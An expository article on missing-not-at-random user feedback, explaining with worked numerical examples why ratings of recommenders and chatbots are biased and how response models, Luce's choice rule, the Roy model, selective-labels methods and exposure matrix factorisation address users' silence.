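# Missing-not-at-random feedback: why users do not respond to algorithmic outputs, and how to model their silence

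## How a user's silence becomes a missing label

Feedback is missing not at random when whether a user responds depends on what the response would have been. This can happen wherever a system learns from people's reactions to its own outputs. When a streaming service recommends a film, a mail program files a message as spam, or a chatbot answers a question, the user can usually say whether the result was good but rarely does. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) in nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers.

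Companies rely on these few ratings to measure quality and to train the next version of the system. Whether the ratings are reliable for these purposes depends on which users stay silent. If users who rate are similar to those who don't, having few ratings only makes the estimates less precise. If annoyed users are more likely to rate than contented ones, the average rating mostly reflects the annoyed users, and collecting more ratings the same way makes the average more precise without correcting the bias. The terms for this problem come from 1970s work on the statistics of incomplete data, where the gaps are things like skipped survey questions and missed clinic visits.

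### The record

Suppose a system shows a user an output x, such as a recommendation, a predicted label or an answer. We also include in x anything the system can infer about the output, such as its topic. The latent outcome y* is the label the user would give if they responded, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The response a is 1 if the user supplies a label and 0 if they stay silent. The system stores a label y, which equals y* when a = 1 and is empty when a = 0, so the log holds x and a for every output but y* for only some. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses the same setup for ratings of chatbot answers, with different notation.

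The latent outcome y* is the user's opinion of an answer, which can differ from whether the answer is correct. A correct answer can frustrate a developer who does not understand it, as Nam and colleagues point out, and a subtly wrong one can please. If a user never scrolled down to an answer, y* stands for the opinion they would have had. Statisticians similarly assume that a missing entry hides a real value, but that assumption can fail. The textbook section *Concepts in incomplete data* gives the example of a clinical trial in which a patient has died, so their quality-of-life score is undefined.

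### Ratings, behaviour and the steps before a label

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as a click or a copy, that the system treats as a rating. Explicit feedback takes the user more effort and can express dislike as well as liking, while researchers have typically taken implicit feedback as a sign of liking only, according to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). The two overlap, because some users now click or linger on purpose to steer what their feed shows next.

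The important statistical difference between kinds of feedback is whether the system can tell a missing label from a negative one. With thumbs ratings it can, because no thumb means no label. With clicks it often cannot, because a user who did not click may have disliked the item or never seen it. *Concepts in incomplete data* describes the same problem in a questionnaire that asks people to tick each disease they have. An empty box may be a "no" or a skipped question, and telling them apart requires an extra assumption about how people fill in forms.

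In a conversation, users can also show dissatisfaction without pressing a button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts negative feedback in chats into four kinds, in which the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, supplies the correction or asks for something the answer left out. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of developers' follow-up prompts and found some sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 7% were negative and 1% positive. The model agreed with human readers on 75% of a checked sample, so the extra labels contain errors. They are also selective. The researchers suggest that developers often have to complain or clarify to get a better answer, but don't need to say thanks. Mouse movements and gaze leave a trace whatever the user thinks of the answer, and Chang, Gomez and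 colleagues recorded both from 59 paid workers over 1,336 questions in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). Adding these traces to a model that predicts users' preferences raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%, which is a real gain but still far less reliable than a stated opinion.

Before an output gets an explicit label, the user has to see it (exposure), act on it, for instance by running the suggested code or watching the film, and then report what they thought. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of these steps. Suppose half of all users see an answer, 40% of those try it, and then 10% of the satisfied and 50% of the dissatisfied leave a rating. The response rate for good answers, r1, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%. For bad answers the rate, r0, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. The response ratio κ = r0 / r1 is 5, so a dissatisfied user is five times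 as likely to respond as a satisfied one. The first two steps cancel out of the ratio because, in this example, they do not depend on quality. They would not cancel if bad answers looked bad at a glance and users left them untried. Whether a user takes the last step depends on how much trouble it is to rate and what they expect to gain from it.

### Three ways for labels to be missing

A response model is a formula for P(a = 1 | y*, x), the probability that a user responds given the latent outcome y* and the output x. These models are usually classified by which of the two variables the probability depends on.

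Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability is a constant:

P(a = 1 | y*, x) = c

They are missing at random (MAR) if it may vary with what the system observes, but not with the unseen outcome once x is fixed:

P(a = 1 | y*, x) = π(x)

Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) if their absence still depends on y* after the analyst has taken x into account. The name "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many newcomers, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern under MAR as long as the system observes whatever produces it. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, from the same textbook, illustrates all three with a weighing scale. A flat battery loses readings completely at random. A scale that fails more often on soft surfaces loses them at random, provided someone noted the surface. A scale that fails more often under heavy objects loses them not at random, because the unrecorded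 weight causes the gap.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are good and 300 are bad. If 5% of users respond whatever the quality, the system collects 35 positive and 15 negative ratings, so 70% are positive. The missing labels are MCAR, and the small sample is representative apart from chance variation.

Now suppose the answers fall into two topics of 500 each. In topic A, 60% of answers are good and 10% of users respond; in topic B, 80% are good and 2% respond. Within a topic, answer quality does not affect whether the user responds, so the labels are MAR given the topic. Topic A yields 30 positive and 20 negative ratings, topic B yields 8 and 2, and the pooled share is 38 out of 60, or 63%. This is too low because topic A, where fewer answers are good, supplies five times as many ratings as topic B. Reweighting corrects this by averaging the share of good ratings in each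 topic (60% and 80%), weighted by the topics' true sizes, which the log contains. The result is 70%. An equivalent method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each rating by one divided by its probability of being observed. Each rating in topic A then counts 10 times and each in topic B 50 times, which recovers the 700 good answers and 300 bad ones.

In the third version the topics stay the same, but the labels are MNAR because users respond to 2% of good answers and 10% of bad ones in both topics. There are 14 positive ratings and 30 negative ones, so 32% of the ratings are positive. Bayes' rule gives the same share, as 0.02 × 0.7 divided by the overall response rate of 0.044.

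Of the 956 silent users here, 686 (72%) received a good answer, which is close to the true rate for all users. In textbook cases of missing data, it is often the observed values that are close to the truth. In a worked example of blood pressure readings in *Nonignorable missing data*, the missing 12% of values average 138.6 against a true mean of 150, while the recorded values average 151.6. With user ratings, nearly all the values are missing, and the distortion is in the few that analysts see.

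### When the response model can stay out of the analysis

Before 1976, statisticians commonly assumed that values went missing completely at random, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018). Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, noted that most articles on missing values ignored what had caused them, and asked when that is justified. The standard answer comes from Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. An analyst who works from the likelihood (the probability of the data, read as a function of the unknown parameters) may ignore the cause of the gaps if the data are missing at random and the parameters of the response model are distinct from those of the outcome model. Missingness that meets both conditions is called ignorable.

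The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let θ stand for the parameters of the outcome model, P(y* | x), and φ for those of the response model. A rated output contributes the probability of its label times the probability of a response. For a silent output the label is unknown, so its contribution is a sum over both possibilities:

P(y* = 1 | x) × P(a = 0 | y* = 1, x) + P(y* = 0 | x) × P(a = 0 | y* = 0, x)

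Under MAR the two probabilities of silence are equal, so they factor out of the sum, and the remaining outcome probabilities add up to 1. Unrated outputs therefore contribute nothing that involves θ, and the likelihood splits into one factor for θ, which depends only on the rated outputs, and another for φ, which depends on the pattern of responses and silences. Under MNAR the two probabilities differ, so they do not factor out. Each user's silence then carries some information about quality, but an analyst can use it only by knowing how silence depends on quality.

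Distinctness means that any value of the parameters θ can occur with any value of φ. A Bayesian analysis also requires independent priors on the two. Analysts usually assume this condition holds without much thought, and many call missingness ignorable as soon as MAR holds. The condition is somewhat doubtful for feedback, because people may well respond more on topics with many bad answers.

Suppose an analyst knew that the response rate in any topic equals 0.34 minus 0.4 times its share of good answers. That rule fits the two topics above exactly (10% at 60% good, 2% at 80%), and MAR still holds, since within a topic no user's decision to respond depends on the quality of the answer they received. Yet the response count alone, 50 out of 500 users in topic A, now gives an estimate of 60% good answers, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The 50 ratings give the same estimate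 with a standard error of about 7 points. An analyst who leaves out the response model still gets an estimate centred on the right value, but discards the more precise source of evidence. Galati (2019), in *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference*, treats distinctness as the investigator's choice, because it fails when the investigator wants to impose a relation between the two sets of parameters.

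Even when missingness is ignorable, the analyst has to include the observed variables that drive the response. In the two-topic example, an analyst who leaves out the topic gets 63% again. Galati adds that by "correct inferences" Rubin seems to mean only inferences that agree with those from the full model, which includes the response part, so ignorability does not fix a badly chosen model of quality.

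Statisticians also use MAR in two senses. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) calls these realised MAR and everywhere MAR. It describes an exchange of letters in which two statisticians, each using a different definition, disagreed about whether a data set with no gaps could fail to be missing at random. The difference hardly matters for a single yes-or-no rating, at least if users decide independently of one another whether to respond. Once even one user has stayed silent about outputs of some kind x, realised MAR requires silence to be equally probable for good and bad outputs of that kind. The probability of responding must then be equal too, since it is one minus the probability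 of silence. With response rates of a few percent, practically every kind of output has some silent users.

### Why reweighting fails when silence depends on quality

Reweighting by topic corrected the estimate for the MAR version of the 1,000 answers, but not for the MNAR version. There, topic A gets 6 positive and 20 negative ratings, or 23% good, when the true share is 60%. Topic B gets 8 positive and 10 negative, or 44% good, when the true share is 80%. Averaging the two by topic size gives 34%.

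| Version of the 1,000 answers | Who responds | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Raw share good | Share after reweighting by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 5% of all users | 35 | 15 | 70% | 70% |
| MAR | 10% in topic A, 2% in topic B | 38 | 22 | 63% | 70% |
| MNAR | 2% if good, 10% if bad | 14 | 30 | 32% | 34% |

Reweighting corrects the mix of topics, and here the mix of topics was never the main problem. The ratings are already wrong inside each topic. In any group whose true share of good outputs is q, the expected share of good ratings is

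q / (q + κ(1 − q))

With κ = 5, the share of good ratings is below q in every group that contains both good and bad answers, however the analyst draws the groups. Using finer topics reduces the bias only as far as it separates good answers from bad, and the bias vanishes only when every group is all good or all bad. Raising all response rates by the same factor does not help either, because the formula depends only on their ratio. If 20% of satisfied users responded and every dissatisfied one did, the share of good ratings would still be 32%.

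Weighting each positive rating by 50 and each negative one by 10 would recover the 700 good answers and 300 bad ones from the 44 ratings. But these weights are 1/r1 and 1/r0, and calculating them from the log requires knowing how many of the silent users received a good answer. The log contains only two counts, 14 positive and 30 negative ratings out of 1,000 answers, which can't determine three unknowns: the share of good answers and the two response rates. The log also can't be used to test whether the data are MAR or MNAR, because that test would need the missing labels.

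Morandi and Viswanathan ran much the same comparison at a larger scale. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by the language model GPT-4, and counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as good. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics by text similarity, dropping about half of the material because it fitted no topic, and then simulated users who rate only some of the answers. The true share of good answers was 62%. When response rates differed only between topics, the raw share was off by 2.5 percentage points, and weighting by each topic's response rate reduced the error to within 0.2 points. When dissatisfied users within a topic were up to ten times more likely to respond, the raw share fell to 26% and the weighted share reached only 38%. Because the users were simulated, the experiment confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence of how real people act. Morandi and Viswanathan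 describe the whole problem as MNAR, but their starting assumption, that responding is unrelated to quality within a topic, is MAR given the topic. Their more elaborate models relax this assumption.

Real ratings do not reveal the response ratio κ, but estimates of user satisfaction depend heavily on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up in 75.7% of the 42,857 interactions rated in October 2024. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, about 76% of all answers pleased their users. The formula gives 94% if dissatisfied users were five times as likely to rate (κ = 5), and 61% if they were half as likely (κ = 0.5). The paper warns that raters are a self-selected group whose rates do not generalize to all traffic, but it treats trends within the ratings as informative. That is reasonable only if κ stays constant.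 The positive share fell to 73.4% in November, and a rise of about 13% in κ would have produced the same drop with no change in the answers.

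## The choice to respond as a comparison of utilities

Response rates of 2% and 10% describe how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate an answer, but not why the rates differ. The reason matters for predicting how a change, such as making the rating buttons easier to find, will affect the ratings. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, model users as choosing between giving a label and staying silent, with probabilities that depend on how much each option is worth to them. The paper is theoretical and reports no data on real users.

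### The learner's update

The model concerns a learner, an algorithm that predicts labels and revises its predictions in rounds. What it has learned so far is a hypothesis h, a rule that gives the probability of each label for any output. In round t the learner shows an output x, and the user either supplies a label or stays silent. The learner combines this record, d = (x, y, a), with what it believed before:

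p(hₜ | d) ∝ p(y | x, a, h*) × p(a | y*, x, h*) × p(x | hₜ₋₁) × p(hₜ₋₁)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner computes the right-hand side for every candidate hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to 1. The last factor is its belief after the previous round. The factor before that, p(x | hₜ₋₁), is the probability that the learner would show this output given what it had learned, and it is very uneven across films for a recommender that shows only those it predicts the user will like. The symbol h* is the target hypothesis, the rule that would best predict this user's labels. Given the target, p(y | x, a, h*) is the probability of the stored label and p(a | y*, x, h*) is the probability of the user's decision to respond or stay silent.

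An ordinary learner leaves out the factor for the user's decision, which is safe only if the missing labels are ignorable. Including it takes more work. The learner does not know h*, so to apply Bayes' rule it has to calculate, for each candidate hypothesis, how probable the record would be if that hypothesis were h*. It also does not know y* for a silent user, so it has to average the response factor over both possible outcomes.

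The response factor contains h* as well as y* and x, so a response can depend on what the user wants from the system in general, not only on the output in front of them. For example, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found many attempts to get around a chatbot's rules among the prompts that users followed with praise. The praise was apparently meant to encourage the model to keep complying. Another user might like an answer just as much but have no such reason to praise it. Nasraoui and Shafto also expect people's choices to reflect their guesses about why the system showed them something. In the calculations below, users differ only in y*, so h* drops out.

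### Luce's choice rule

For the response factor, Nasraoui and Shafto use a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s:

p(a = 1 | y*, x, h*) = U(1) / (U(0) + U(1))

U(1) is the utility of responding and U(0) the utility of staying silent, each for a given y*, x and h*. Both are positive. Only their ratio affects the probability of responding, so an analyst can set U(0) to 1. A user responds half the time if the two utilities are equal, and 10% of the time if U(1) is a ninth of U(0).

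If we write each utility as an exponential, U = e^v, the rule becomes the softmax function, which machine-learning systems use to turn scores into probabilities. The scores v can be negative as well as positive. With two options the probability of responding depends only on the difference between the scores:

p(a = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(1) − v(0)))

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out the two assumptions from which Luce derived this form. The first is that each option in any pair has some chance of being picked. The second, the choice axiom, is that the chance of picking an option from a full menu equals the chance that the pick is on any given shorter list containing that option, times the chance of picking the option when only the shorter list is offered. It follows that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is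 on the menu.

Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions, described in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a survey of research on choice (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006). A person always takes the option with the highest utility, but each utility has a random part that varies from one occasion to the next. If the random parts are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities take the softmax form, which economists call the multinomial logit model. The randomness can represent things the analyst does not see, such as whether the user is in a hurry, so users need not be choosing at random.

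### Effort and anger

Nasraoui and Shafto give two examples of what might change the utilities. People will tend not to respond if responding takes a lot of effort, and responding may seem more worthwhile when the outcome is very bad, as with an angry customer. Effort on its own changes how many people respond, but anger makes the utility of responding depend on y*, which makes the missing labels MNAR.

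With U(0) = 1, Luce's rule gives U(1) = r / (1 − r) for a response rate r. The running example from here on is the MNAR version of the 1,000 answers. In it, the utility of responding is 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.020 for a satisfied user and 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.111 for a dissatisfied one. If rating becomes more of a nuisance and both utilities halve, the response rates fall to about 1% and 5.3%. About half as many users respond, but the share of positive ratings falls only from 32% to 31%.

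| Utility of responding | Response rate, good answers (r1) | Response rate, bad answers (r0) | Response ratio κ | Share of ratings that are positive | Share of silent users with a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1.0% | 5.3% | 5.2 | 31% | 71% |
| As in the running example | 2% | 10% | 5.0 | 32% | 72% |
| 10 times higher | 17% | 53% | 3.1 | 43% | 80% |
| 100 times higher | 67% | 92% | 1.4 | 63% | 90% |

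The mixture of respondents barely changes at low rates because a small utility is almost equal to the response rate it produces. Halving both utilities then roughly halves both rates and leaves κ almost unchanged. At high rates, dissatisfied users approach the 100% ceiling first, satisfied users catch up, and κ falls towards 1. Making it easier to rate therefore reduces the bias in this model, but mostly when a large share of users respond. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why chatbot users seldom give detailed feedback, examines how interface changes could draw out more of it. Such changes can make each response more useful, but at response rates of a few percent they would probably leave the mixture of respondents much the same.

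This result depends on how effort enters the formula. Halving U(1) is equivalent to subtracting a constant from the score v(1), which is how a penalty usually enters a softmax model. If effort instead subtracts a fixed 0.0102 from U(1) for every user, satisfied users again respond 1% of the time, but dissatisfied users still respond 9.2% of the time. κ then rises from 5 to 9, and only 20% of ratings are positive. Luce's rule allows both versions. A company could test which is more accurate by making rating slightly harder for a random half of its users and comparing the share of positive ratings between the two halves.

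Delight, like anger, can prompt people to respond. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that Claude's users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably problematic. If so, the utility of responding depends on the strength of the user's opinion, and r1 is an average over delighted users and merely contented ones. An update that turned adequate answers into excellent ones would raise r1, and therefore the share of positive ratings, even if the number of good answers stayed the same.

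*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) restates the model and defines an "imbalanced human action ratio", r1 / r0, for simulations of systems that learn over many rounds. This ratio is the inverse of κ, so it equals 0.2 in the running example.

### Objections to Luce's rule

In a footnote, Nasraoui and Shafto acknowledge that Luce's rule and softmax have known problems as models of human choice. They cite a 1960 review of Luce's book by the economist Gérard Debreu and the survey by Rieskamp and colleagues.

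Debreu's objection concerns menus of three or more options. As Rieskamp and colleagues retell it, a music lover tends to choose a recording of a Beethoven symphony over one of a Debussy quartet. A shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. The music lover splits the Beethoven choices between the two recordings, and Debussy becomes the most likely choice. Luce's rule can't produce this reversal. If the first Beethoven wins 60% of the time against Debussy, and the second is just as attractive, the rule gives each Beethoven 37.5% and Debussy 25%. A more plausible split is 30%, 30% and 40%.

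This objection does not apply when a user can only rate or not rate, but it would if a chatbot with a thumbs-down button added a second button for reporting a problem. Suppose a dissatisfied user has a 10% chance of clicking thumbs-down and finds the new button equally attractive. Under Luce's rule, the chance of a complaint would rise to 18%. If users see the two buttons as interchangeable, it will stay near 10%, split between them. The same difficulty can arise when an analyst treats thumbs-up, thumbs-down, a written comment and silence as four separate options.

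For a single yes-or-no choice, Luce's rule does not restrict the data. Any response rate between 0% and 100% corresponds to some value of U(1), which is how the figures 0.020 and 0.111 came about. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that for choices between pairs the rule rests on Luce's "product rule", which links people's pairwise choices among three options. The rule is therefore testable only when an analyst claims that a utility stays the same, or changes in a stated way, from one comparison to another.

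The survey's other evidence on such claims is mixed. In a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, people accepted or rejected gambles, a yes-or-no choice much like the choice to respond. As the prize grew, the share of acceptances rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, the shape that softmax produces. But people also violate Luce's rule when they choose between two options. The rule implies that if people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, then they choose A over C at a rate at least as high as the higher of those two rates. When Rumelhart and Greeno (1971) asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, 46% of triplets violated this condition. Two studies of choices between gambles found violations in about a quarter of triplets.

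In another experiment by Busemeyer (1985), people chose between a gamble and a certain amount. When the alternative was a certain loss of one cent, they took a low-risk gamble 75% of the time and a high-risk gamble 56% of the time. When it was a certain gain of one cent, they took the low-risk gamble 30% of the time and the high-risk gamble 50% of the time. The more popular gamble changed between the two cases, so no fixed utility for each gamble can fit both. The usual explanation is that the high-risk gamble's variable payoff makes it hard to compare with a certain amount, so choices involving it stay closer to 50%. Complaining to a company is a little like the high-risk gamble, since it may not fix the problem. An analyst who estimates U(1) from users at leisure and uses it to predict what the same users will do at work could go wrong for the same reason.

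The most serious problem for a yes-or-no response is probably that users differ. Rieskamp and colleagues describe "mixed logit" models, in which each person follows the softmax rule with their own weights, so the population as a whole need not follow it. Suppose 88% of users never rate anything, and the other 12% rate one in six good answers and five in six bad ones. The overall rates are still 2% and 10%, but for these raters U(1) is 0.2 after a good answer and 5 after a bad one. If a change in effort halves both values, the overall rates fall to 1.1% and 8.6%, κ rises from 5 to almost 8, and the share of positive ratings falls from 32% to 23%. The mix of positive and negative ratings stays stable under a change in effort only if each user's own response rates are low, which low average rates do not guarantee.

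### What a learner can infer from silence

The response rates determine how much a learner can infer from a silence. By Bayes' rule, a silence multiplies the odds of a good answer by (1 − r1) / (1 − r0), which is 0.98 / 0.90, or 1.09, in the running example. That raises the probability of a good answer from 70% to 72%, the share already counted among the silent users. A response, even with its label hidden, multiplies the odds by r1 / r0, or 0.2, so it is much stronger evidence.

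Now suppose users rate 20% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. The response ratio κ is 4, so the selection among those who respond is slightly milder than before. But a silence now multiplies the odds that the answer was good by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, and about 90% of silent users received a good answer. Silence is less informative at low response rates because most users then stay silent whether the answer was good or bad.

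The response rate in the log limits how large the share of good answers among silent users can be. If a share q of all answers is good and a share R of users respond, the limit is q / (1 − R), reached only if every response comes from a dissatisfied user. In the running example, R is 4.4% and the limit is 73%. Nam and colleagues found a response rate of 0.6%. At that rate, if 70% of all turns had satisfied the developer, between 69.8% and 70.4% of the unrated turns would have too, whatever the response ratio.

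Silence from some users is more informative than silence from others. In the version with habitual raters, 120 of the 1,000 answers go to them, and 76 of these get no rating. Of those 76, 70 (92%) are good. The remaining 880 answers go to people who never rate, so their silence leaves the probability that an answer is good at exactly 70%. A system that tracks who usually rates can therefore learn something when those people don't rate an answer.

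Small amounts of evidence also add up. In topic B of the running example, where 80% of the answers are good, the log contains 8 positive ratings, 10 negative ratings and 482 silences. Suppose a learner initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that 80% of the answers in this topic are good and that 60% are. A positive rating is 4/3 as probable under the 80% hypothesis as under the 60% one, and a negative rating is half as probable. If the learner ignores the silences, the 18 ratings favour the wrong hypothesis, 60%, by about 100 to 1.

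A learner that knows the response rates can use the silences too. Under the 80% hypothesis, the probability of silence is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 96.4%. Under the 60% hypothesis it is 94.8%. Each silence is only 1.7% more probable if 80% of the answers are good, but 482 silences multiply the odds by about 3,200. This outweighs the ratings, and the learner favours the right hypothesis by about 31 to 1, because a topic in which 40% of the answers are bad would be expected to draw more complaints.

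The correct estimate here depends entirely on the assumed rates of 2% and 10%. A learner that assumed equal rates for good and bad answers would confidently estimate 60% from the same 500 records.

### Choosing before the outcome is known

The comparison so far assumes that the user has experienced the output and is deciding whether to report on it. Many signals come from an earlier decision, such as whether to run the suggested code or watch the recommended film, when the utility of acting depends on what the user expects. A company can recover unreported opinions by paying people to rate, but someone who never ran the code has not formed an opinion of how it worked and could only guess.

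Suppose 700 of a system's 1,000 answers are good, and 90% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones look right at first sight. Users try every answer that looks right to them and no others, so they try 630 good answers and 120 bad ones. Of these 750 answers, 84% are good, compared with 28% of the 250 that nobody tries. Even if everyone who tried an answer reported honestly, their reports would overestimate the system's quality by 14 percentage points.

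The meaning of silence therefore depends on when users make the choice. When annoyed users speak up, the silent are slightly more likely than average to have had a good answer, whereas when hopeful users act, those who do nothing are much more likely than average to have had a bad one. Both kinds of selection can also happen in sequence. If the users who try an answer then rate 2% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, the system collects about 13 positive ratings and 12 negative ones. About half the ratings are then positive, although 70% of all answers were good, as were 84% of those that users tried.

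In this example the user's choice depends on y* only through a first impression, which the system does not record. If the system did record the impression, the labels would be missing at random given the impression. Reweighting would still fail, because nobody tried the answers that looked wrong, so that group has no labels to reweight.

Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1951, when A. D. Roy asked how people sort themselves between occupations. In Roy's example, each worker has some skill at both hunting and fishing but can practise only one, and picks whichever pays them more. Suppose every worker would earn 6 from hunting, while half would earn 10 from fishing and the other half 4. The first half fish and the second half hunt, so the average fisherman earns 10 and the average hunter 6. A hunter who took this difference as the gain from switching would expect to earn 4 more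 but would earn 2 less. Comparing averages in this way was normal when Roy wrote, according to *Roy Model Simple Case*, teaching notes on the article.

The same reasoning applies to feedback, with using a suggested piece of code and writing one's own in place of hunting and fishing. Whether a developer tries the suggestion depends on its advantage over the alternative. An expert may skip a good suggestion because writing the code is just as quick. If suggestions work best for experts, the people who try them will have worse results than the average user would have had, and the bias will be in the opposite direction from the example above. Roy's question, whether the best hunters hunt, likewise has no general answer. It depends on how widely each skill varies and how closely the two are correlated. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, found that most of the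 main implications of the standard version, in which the logarithms of skills follow a normal distribution, also hold for a wider family of distributions.

Heckman (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Overview* that people who choose based on expectations may regret the choice afterwards, because the result did not cover its cost or because another option would have been better. In the example, the 120 users who tried a bad answer are in this position. The system can learn only from them that an answer looked right but was wrong.

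### The selective-labels problem

Sometimes the person who decides is not the person whose outcome is at stake. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if a judge released them. Judges release people they expect to return, and they judge this partly from things no data set records, such as how the defendant behaves in court. Among defendants who look identical in the data, the released ones are therefore likely to be better risks than the detained ones. A model that learns only from released defendants will tend to underestimate the risk of detained ones.

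The problem also affects tests of existing models. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy measured on observed outcomes may be too high where it matters most. If a model rates a group of defendants as dangerous and judges detain them, nobody finds out whether they would have stayed out of trouble. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

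*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail also involves a second decision, because the defendant may or may not pay any amount the judge sets. Some outcomes are missing because a judge expected trouble, and others because a defendant could not afford bail. These two kinds of missing outcomes need different response models, since being short of money may have little to do with whether someone would return for trial.

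One approach is to fill in the missing labels by assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that counts a case as negative when several decision-makers consistently reject it. A recommender makes the same assumption when it treats a film nobody plays as disliked. In the example with first impressions, this assumption would be right about 180 of the 250 untried answers and wrong about the other 70.

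Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges to avoid guessing at missing outcomes. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 60 out of 100, of whom 9 fail to return to court. To compare a model with the strict judge, the analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, ranks them by the model's predicted risk and removes the 30 riskiest. The court knows what happened to the remaining 60 because the lenient judge released them all. If 5 of them failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison assumes that the model would also have detained the 10 people the lenient judge kept in jail, so it works best when the lenient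 judge releases almost everyone.

One could apply this method to a coding assistant by treating developers who try nearly every suggestion as the lenient judges. Random assignment would be the weak point, because developers bring their own questions to the assistant, and those who try every suggestion may well be asking for simpler code.

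## Silence with more than one cause

A developer who never rates a coding assistant's answer may have agreed with it and copied it, disliked it and given up, been too busy to rate it, or never scrolled down to it. The log has the same missing rating in all four cases. Agreement is evidence that the answer was good and giving up is evidence that it was bad, but a busy developer or an unseen answer may reveal nothing about quality. The response rates r1 and r0 average over these causes. A model that separates the causes can learn more from each missing rating, but only if the data contain information that distinguishes them.

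Other systems have the same ambiguity. Search engine users who leave without clicking may be satisfied, dissatisfied, interrupted or just browsing, according to *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021). In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people plan their day, participants left the last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations (32%). The researchers suggest that people who skipped a question may not have been paying attention, may have ignored it, or may have meant to answer it but the chatbot changed the subject first.

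### Never seen, or seen and unwanted

The problem is worst for click logs, which contain no dislikes. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) introduced exposure matrix factorisation (ExpoMF), which estimates whether a user never saw an unclicked item or saw it and passed it over.

Suppose half of all listeners come across a song, and those who do play it 80% of the time if it suits their taste and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Among listeners whom the song suits, 50% never come across it and another 10% come across it but don't play it. If a listener whom the song suits hasn't played it, the probability that they came across it is therefore 10/60, or 17%. For a listener whom the song doesn't suit, the probability is 49%, close to the initial 50%.

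ExpoMF makes this calculation for every user and item, and it has to learn people's tastes at the same time. It describes user u by a list of numbers θᵤ and item i by a list βᵢ of the same length. The predicted preference is θᵤ·βᵢ, the sum of the products of matching entries. Let μ be the probability that the user comes across the item, before anyone looks at the clicks. If the user does come across it, the model treats the click record (1 or 0) as a draw from a bell curve centred on the predicted preference, with variance 1/λ. If not, the record is always 0. The probability of exposure given no click is then

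P(exposed | no click) = μ N(0 | θᵤ·βᵢ, 1/λ) / (μ N(0 | θᵤ·βᵢ, 1/λ) + 1 − μ)

where N(0 | θᵤ·βᵢ, 1/λ) is the height of the bell curve at 0. The height is small when the predicted preference is high, so the formula attributes a missing click on an appealing item to lack of exposure. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 10, a predicted preference of 1 gives an exposure probability of 0.8%, and a predicted preference of 0 gives 56%.

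The 56% is odd, because a missing click should never make exposure more likely. It happens because the height of a bell curve, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Liang and colleagues found such increases for most songs in one listener's record and interpreted them as a sign that the listener did not want those songs. That inference points in a reasonable direction, but the increase itself comes from using a bell curve to model a yes-or-no record.

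Tastes and exposures are both unknown, so the method estimates them in turn, beginning with random numbers for the tastes. It uses the formula to calculate the exposure probability of every unclicked pair of user and item, and sets the probability of every clicked pair to 1. It then refits the tastes to the click record, weighting each entry by its exposure probability, so an unclicked item with a probability of 0.8% counts for less than a hundredth as much as a click. It also updates each item's μ to roughly the average exposure probability across users, which makes μ higher for popular items. It repeats these steps until its predictions for a validation set of clicks stop improving.

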